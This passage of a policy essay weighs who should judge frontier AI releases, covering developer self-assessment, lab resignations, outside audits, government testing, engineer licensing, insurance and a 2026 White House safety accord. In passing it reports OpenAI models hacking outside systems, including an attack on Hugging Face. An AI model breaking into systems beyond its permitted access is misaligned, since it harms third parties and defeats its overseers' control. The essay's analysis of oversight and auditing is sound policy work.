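The companies also seem to have more freedom than the argument implies. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and its representatives said they had discussed a development pause with Anthropic and Google, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Pausing did not put OpenAI out of business, though giving up a product would be a much larger loss than a short pause.

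### Judges in their own case

The people who decide on a release usually have a lot of money at stake. In September 2026, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

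A developer's check of its own system provides some information, but less than an independent check. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system is beneficial. If the developer would report a net benefit for 95% of beneficial systems and 60% of harmful ones, a favorable report raises that chance to 86%. If an independent examiner would approve 90% of beneficial systems and only 20% of harmful ones, approval raises it to 95%.

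Some employees have left because of these pressures. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, and told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Benton gives a similar reason, that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks luck is part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. He was about to join METR, which assesses such companies from outside.

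Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making models behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building, according to paddo. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for years. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's pause in training and said that safe development starts with what the companies do themselves.

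Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He and Benton worried mainly about future superintelligence, so their departures don't show that any existing product does more harm than good. But the departures do strongly suggest that competition affects how carefully companies check, especially since Anthropic's own leaders accept much of the criticism.

Commercial interest may also influence which dangers a company talks about. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the focus on existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as the use of AI in war. A company could honestly check the harms it chose to examine but leave out the ones that embarrass it.

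Companies do have an incentive to make their products safe, because unsafe ones can drive customers away. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". The incentive is strong when customers can trace an injury to the product, but weaker when a chatbot talks someone out of going to the hospital, because people may never find out that the advice was wrong.

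### Audits, government tests, licenses and insurance

One remedy is to have outsiders verify what the company reports. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving private auditors secure access to models, training records and staff. They define four levels of assurance. The best current practice matches the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

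An auditor who depends on a company for business may hesitate to criticize it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit body, modeled on the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI, so they may benefit from the proposal, but outside reviewers have often lacked the access it calls for.

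A government tester doesn't depend on the company for business. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates some models that companies submit voluntarily. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch. Ten days after the signing, the government's restriction on Fable 5 nevertheless took that model offline. A review before the launch might have settled that dispute with much less disruption.

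Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, doubts that companies, governments or courts will solve the problem. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that companies put profit first, officials lack expertise and sometimes defer to industry, and plaintiffs rarely win. She would require engineers who build commercial AI to hold licenses, follow technical and ethical standards, and risk losing their livelihood if they fall below a minimum standard of care. Her main example is COVID-19, for which developers produced hundreds of AI tools, building, testing and deploying some within four weeks. Studies found basic errors and concluded that none of the tools was ready for real patients.

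Licensing would help prevent errors of that kind, because a competent engineer could have recognized them. It would help less with a chatbot whose harms appear only when millions of people use it, since no training yet teaches engineers to predict those harms. Licenses could also protect staff who object. If a release needed a licensed engineer's signature, and signing a false assessment meant losing the license, executives would find it harder to dismiss a warning.

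Liability makes developers pay for some harms after they occur, and insurance can make them pay for the risk before release, through premiums. Suppose an insurer expects a chatbot to cause $5 million in claims a year. If an audit and repairs would halve those claims, the insurer could cut the premium by up to $2.5 million, so a company that could do both for $1 million would have a financial reason to. This works only if insurance policies cover AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require companies that sell to the state to have explicit coverage for those risks.

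| Remedy | Who judges | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Private auditor | Before release and after major changes | Depends on the company for access and often for payment |
| Government testing | Public agency | Before release, if the company agrees | Currently voluntary in the US |
| Licensed engineers | Engineers and a licensing body | During development | Little agreement on what competent practice is |
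| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | After harm, or when setting a premium | Misses harms that nobody traces or can pay for |

All four concentrate on harm. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover false medical information and addiction as well as weapons, a broader range than most companies' frameworks cover. The auditors would verify claims about safety and security, but the proposed standard would also require someone to verify claims about benefits.

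### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises four layers of control:

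1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

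The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for the companies. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*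 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap still matters.

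The accord could still improve on current practice. OpenAI, for example, would have an outsider check whether its models can break into other companies' systems. But the accord covers only whether controls work. A company could keep every promise in it without finding out whether its chatbot's medical advice helps people, and could release a model before its auditor had finished.

### What other businesses can know

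Developers have much of the information outsiders need about a system, but not all of it. A hospital that builds a triage tool on another company's model knows its own patients and can see which of them come back sicker. In Nairobi, researchers had to study the clinics to learn that officers ignored much of the tool's good advice, because testing the model alone could not have revealed this.

Leaving all the checking to such businesses would be wasteful, though. If 1,000 of them each spent $100,000 to find out whether the same model gets drug doses right, they would spend $100 million answering the same question. The developer should test what all these products have in common, leaving each business to test what is specific to its own.

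This division works only if the developer shares what it knows. Desai lists what a business needs from an assessment, including who carried it out, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. The business also needs to hear about updates, because Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

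A developer that publishes a model's weights may not know who is using the model. Someone who turns that model into a medical adviser should have the duty to check the adviser, because they may be the only one who knows it exists. The original developer should still test for dangerous uses it can foresee, since it can't warn users it doesn't know about.

### Publishing the result and obeying it

Publishing an assessment lets others find mistakes that the company missed or would prefer to overlook. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to get around a filter. Brundage and colleagues would let them publish a redacted report and give the full version to the board and, in some cases, regulators. Most evidence about ordinary benefits and harms, such as the number of dangerous delays in a trial, needs no such protection because it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

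A duty to publish can also discourage a company from asking awkward questions. Someone outside the company should therefore choose at least some of the questions, and the company should register its trials before it knows the results.

A duty to obey the result is harder to defend. The estimate may be wrong, and a company that must cancel a release after a bad result has a reason to design a test that can't produce a bad result. But if the company can ignore any result, the check may become a formality. One compromise is to let the company override a bad result only for reasons it announced in advance, and only if an outsider agrees that they apply. For example, a company that cited its rivals as a reason would have to show that they already offered something worse and that most of its users would otherwise switch to it. There should be no override for catastrophic risks, because nobody could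 correct the mistake afterward.
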